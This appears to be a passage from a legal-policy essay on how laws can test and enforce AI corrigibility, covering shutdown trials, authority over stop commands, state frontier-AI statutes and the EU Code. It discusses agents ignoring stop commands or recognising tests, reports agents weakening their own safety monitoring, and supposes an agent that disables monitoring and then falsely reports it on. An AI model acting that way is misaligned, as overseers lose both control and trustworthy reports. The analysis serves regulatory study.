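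The larger problem is that the result only covers situations like those tested. An agent may stop because it accepts correction, because stopping didn't interfere with its goals in that task, or because it recognized a test. All three produce the same log, but they would lead to different behaviour if the agent were close to finishing something important and sure that the operator had made a mistake. Testers can build such situations, but they can't try them all, and the dangerous ones may be too rare or too expensive to reproduce.

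However, the law routinely accepts evidence from samples. NHTSA crash-tests a few cars to draw conclusions about thousands. Drug regulators approve medicines for millions of people after trials on a few thousand, and examiners pass new drivers after one road test. None of these tests proves how the product or person will always behave. A regulator could likewise treat a model's pass as provisional and withdraw approval if failures appeared in use.

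This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty. In one respect, sampling works better for software than for cars, because copies of a model are identical. But when NHTSA tests a car's brakes at two speeds, it can use physics to estimate how they perform at speeds in between. There is no comparable theory of how an agent's willingness to stop changes with the task, so tests of an agent support a narrower conclusion.

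A legislature could therefore write the narrower conclusion into the rule by requiring an agent to stop within five seconds in 99.9% of scenarios drawn from a published generator, as scored by code. Such a rule could satisfy the Sixth Circuit, and no court would have to decide whether the agent was willing. It would be a mistake to describe a passing agent as "corrigible" without mentioning the scenarios.

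Even a recorded failure can be hard to interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring, and it could not satisfactorily explain whether this was more than excessive persistence at the task. A law against "sabotage" would invite argument over that question, because the word suggests intent. A legislature could avoid this by prohibiting an agent from changing any control on a published list unless its instructions name that control. An investigator could then establish a violation from the instructions and the log. The rule would not cover interference with unlisted controls.

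### Whose correction counts

A corrigible agent should obey a stop command only from someone authorized to give it. Otherwise, a stranger could halt a hospital's scheduling system by typing a sentence. A test of corrigibility therefore has to include commands the agent should ignore, just as a test of refusals has to include questions it should answer.

Developers, businesses that deploy a model, users and governments all have some claim to be able to stop it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* refers to a "lawful instruction" but doesn't specify who may give one. In November 2026, Newsom proposed letting California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). If both plans became law, state officials could order a shutdown that federal officials opposed. Klaassen and Frazier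 (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

If authorised people hold digital credentials, code can check whether a command came with a valid one, but not whether the holder stole the credential or is acting outside their job.

The law could also let more people stop an agent than change it. Any passenger can press an elevator's emergency button, but only a technician may alter its controls. This makes sense where stopping the agent does little harm, as when it is booking travel. It makes less sense for a power grid, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* directs the department to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

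An agent should probably not decide whether a properly authenticated stop command is lawful, because an agent trying to continue could always find a reason to doubt it. The bill already takes this approach with companies. A company may ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours and may go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. An agent could likewise stop first and leave the dispute to people. The same rule would be riskier for modification commands, since a thief with valid credentials could retrain an obedient agent to commit fraud before anyone could object.

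## Duties placed on the developer instead of the model

Legislatures that regulate the most capable models have mostly placed the duties on the developer, because a court can easily find out whether a developer published a safety plan and reported an incident on time, while nobody can certify that a model will always accept correction. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models and a detailed code that developers can sign.

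### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions). Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard.

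The computing threshold comes closer to an objective test than anything else in these laws. For most language models, engineers estimate the number of operations as

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for the laws to apply. A developer can calculate this before training starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, counts that as an advantage but warns that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that developers can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability. Two equally capable models can therefore fall on opposite sides of the laws' computing threshold.

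The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

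| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators, or reasons for not using them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
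| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 200 times what New York or Illinois could impose for a repeat violation. The European Commission can also request access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All these powers are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

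### A standard the company sets for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside testers and the risk that a model will get around oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the state enforces a standard that the developer chose.

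Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run 3,000 shutdown trials before every release, and not to release a model that ignores the command more than three times. The attorney general can prove a violation with only the framework, the test log and the release date. If the developer released the model after only 2,000 trials, it broke the law, and the court does not have to decide whether the model is corrigible.

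Suppose a rival company promises in its framework to take "appropriate measures to maintain human control". Even if its model ignored half of all stop commands, the attorney general would still have to prove that the company's measures were inappropriate. The two sides would call opposing experts, as the court imagined in *LabMD*. As in the chatbot suits, a precise promise exposes a company to more risk than a vague one.

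ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, makes a related objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. No law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and ARI says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework, because a material change requires only that the developer publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

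In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A legislature could make that defense harder by borrowing a rule from contract law, under which courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

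New York's law leaves less room for vague frameworks than California's. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California's requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. A promise of "appropriate measures" gives little detail. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules and demand more information.

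New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act has no such bar. New York gave up an open standard about how dangerous the model is in exchange for duties that a court can mostly check from documents.

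All three states also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about how they follow their frameworks. This helps with vague frameworks, because a company that claims to test "thoroughly" but barely tests has misled the public. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A court would have to work out what the company's staff knew, as it does in a fraud case.

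From 2028, Illinois will also require a large developer to hire an independent firm every year to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The developer must publish the report, with redactions. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. That is true of the processes, but the auditor judges them against a framework the developer wrote, so a company with a weak framework can get a perfect report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may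 lack auditing experience.

### Clauses about what a model does

A few provisions in these laws do describe the model's own behaviour. Each state requires developers to report four types of critical safety incident. One type, which involves both honesty and corrigibility, is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

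An agent might switch off its monitoring while tidying a company's code, then report that the monitoring is still on. The logs would show both the change and the false report. But under these laws, a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One developer might decide that an agent tidying code posed no such risk and report nothing, while another might decide that any model that would disable its monitoring had demonstrated one. Both decisions are forecasts, so a court could rarely determine which developer was wrong. Regulators will probably hear about fewer near misses than one would expect from the clause.

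The clause also covers only deception of the developer, so a model that lies to a customer or creates fake accounts to pressure a stranger does not trigger it. The exception for evaluations applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, so a model that secretly disabled its monitoring during an ordinary coding test could still cause a reportable incident. By contrast, the *AI Kill Switch Act* in Congress would exclude structured testing in general.

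California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" an incident, which gives a company some reason to investigate slowly. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists ten "propensities" for signatories to consider as possible sources of risk, including a tendency to "hallucinate", harmful resistance to goal modification, and "lawlessness". Few of these could serve as legal limits, and the Code does not use them that way. A signatory whose model has one of these tendencies breaches the Code only if it fails to assess and manage the risk as the Code requires.

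The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. It does not require the model to have any intent or belief. A shop's chatbot that repeats incorrect warranty terms it was given would therefore be deceptive under the Code, although it is not lying. Without a test of intent or belief, deception is easier to measure, for example with a customer survey like those used in advertising cases. But the glossary sets no threshold for how often false beliefs must arise before the behaviour counts as systematic.

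The Code is stricter about the quality of tests. Evaluations must be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. They must also have external validity, meaning that the results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. The Sixth Circuit's definition of an objective test includes something like reproducibility but not external validity.

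However, while the Code specifies how good the measurement must be, it largely leaves the developer to define the acceptable level of risk, unlike a vehicle standard, which sets the required result. By contrast, China's refusal standard sets a fixed pass mark but lets each company write its own questions.

### Behaviour documents as commitments

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, so they contain little about ordinary lies or unnecessary refusals. Developers address those in separate documents that describe how they intend their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that companies increasingly publish such documents. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, signatories must give the EU's AI Office the principles a model should follow, the order of priority among principles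 and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system instructions.

These documents mostly describe how a company intends its model to behave, so a model that lies despite a rule against lying does not by itself show that the company misdescribed anything. The company did misdescribe something if it trained the model for some other behaviour, or if it told customers that the model followed the specification when its own tests showed otherwise. SB 53's ban on false statements would rarely apply, because it covers statements about catastrophic risk and the framework. A state would have to use consumer protection law instead, as the attorneys general suing OpenAI have done.

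In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This reasoning resembles Hart's point that lawmakers cannot foresee every case.

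The change may well produce better behaviour, but it makes a breach harder to prove. One transcript can show that a model broke a rule never to deny being an AI, but two careful readers could disagree about whether almost any conversation shows it respecting human agency. OpenAI still sets some firm boundaries, which would be the easiest to enforce.

More detail does not guarantee clarity either. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on scenarios generated to force a choice between two legitimate principles, and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' answers diverged significantly. Where the answers diverged strongly, a specification often contradicted itself or allowed more than one reading. Adam Raine's parents allege a conflict of this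 kind in OpenAI's earlier specification. A company accused of breaking one principle could answer that its model was following another. Ranking the principles would weaken that defense, which is a good reason for the Code to ask for the ranking.

### Existing law as the rule of conduct

A legislature that distrusts company documents could use the law that already governs people. Kolt and colleagues describe this as one branch of "legal alignment." A model would follow the rules that would apply to a human in its position, whether or not they legally bind the model. For example, it would not make fraudulent claims when selling a product or infringe copyright when building a website. They also discuss a proposal to change the law to impose duties on AI systems themselves.

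The Code also compares models with people. Under its definition, a model is lawless if it acts without reasonable regard to duties that the law would impose on "similarly situated persons". The American statutes make the same comparison in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The main attraction of relying on existing law is that legislatures and courts have already defined the prohibited conduct in public. Judges have argued about the meaning of fraud for centuries, whereas a company can quickly rewrite its specification. But crimes like fraud usually depend on intent, so a court would have to consider what a person who did the same thing would have intended. Somebody also has to choose which jurisdiction's law applies. A user in Germany might ask an American company's agent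 to buy something from a seller in Brazil, and Kolt and colleagues list several possible grounds for choosing, including where the agent operates, where its servers are and where the affected people live.

Existing law also covers the three alignment properties unevenly. It punishes fraud and perjury, but not a false claim to have read a book. It often lets people publish technical information that most people would want a model to withhold. An employee must follow a lawful instruction from an employer to stop work, but much of the rest of corrigibility has no human equivalent. Kolt and colleagues accept that the law can only set a lower bound, which other alignment methods would have to supplement.

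### Who fills in the general words

Legislatures often leave technical content to standards bodies. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it words these requirements too generally for a laboratory to test. European standards bodies are supposed to turn the requirements into harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

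The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for AI standards, and the European Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing parts of the Act. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies are meanwhile writing the standards themselves. A company that has to certify its system without a published benchmark must decide what counts as accurate enough. If someone later complains, the company's documentation may be the only definition a court has. The article proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can judge compliance against "something other than the provider's own choices". The state laws' incident deadlines meet that test, but their requirements for the content of frameworks largely do not.

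The article's example of the danger is a Dutch tax agency that used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so no outside limit forced the agency to stop before the harm accumulated.

American employment law shows how a regulator can fill such a gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring tests that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it does not say how large a disparity has to be. Federal guidelines from 1978 supplied a figure. They generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of a problem if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass a test, the ratio is

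45 / 60 = 0.75,

which is below 0.8, so the employer may have to justify the test. Anyone can repeat the calculation, although the guidelines leave some room for judgment about small samples. They date from an era of paper tests, however, and the authorities have not written an equivalent for AI hiring tools.

The accountability problem remains when a standards body does the work, because companies send people to its working groups and have an interest in loose wording. Standards can also be hard to get because the bodies that write them often sell them. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. NHTSA avoids the access problem by making its crash test dummy drawings freely available.

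A standards body also cannot easily settle a conflict that the legislature left in the statute. The AI Act requires both accuracy and effective human oversight, but the most accurate system may be one that people cannot oversee effectively. An engineer can measure each property, but how much accuracy to give up for oversight is a political choice. Canada's proposed AI law, which lapsed in 2025, left so much to later regulations that critics said they could not tell what it would require.

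### Held releases and federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law like the three states', but federal officials have begun to influence which models companies release. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* alleges that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI's other article gives two examples from June 2026. In one, the administration "effectively restricted" Anthropic from deploying its Mythos-class models, and in the other it asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back for a while.

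These examples support a weaker claim than the one ARI makes. Two cases in one month do not establish a regular practice, and asking a company to wait is different from forbidding a release. President Trump set up the federal review of new models by executive order that June, and Latham & Watkins describes it as voluntary. ARI also has a stake in the argument, since it wants Congress to replace informal decisions with rules. Still, a developer that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse a request to wait.

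If officials used unpublished criteria to penalize a company for releasing a model, the company would have a strong fair notice defense, like Chrysler's in the seat belt case. But if the company agrees to delay the release, it has no penalty to challenge, and the public learns little about the officials' concerns. Other developers could not learn from the decision what their own models must do, which is also a problem with China's undisclosed licensing tests.

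Several proposals would strengthen federal oversight. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a legislative blueprint, and a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states. ARI's blueprint would apply to developers that pass this threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write their own frameworks, but a federal regulator would set and periodically update minimum standards for their content. Each framework would have to state thresholds in terms of model behaviour or evaluation results, so a promise of "appropriate measures" alone would not be enough.

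ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. This government review addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit. The government could also halt a dangerous model by emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

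It would be harder to set the minimum for "autonomy", one of ARI's five risk areas, which includes misalignment and loss of control. A regulator could require a set number of shutdown trials and a maximum failure rate, but the results would cover only situations like those tested. ARI would also forbid the regulator to lower the safety margin from one cycle to the next. That would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules, but if the first minimum was based on a poor test, officials might struggle to replace the test without appearing to weaken the standard.
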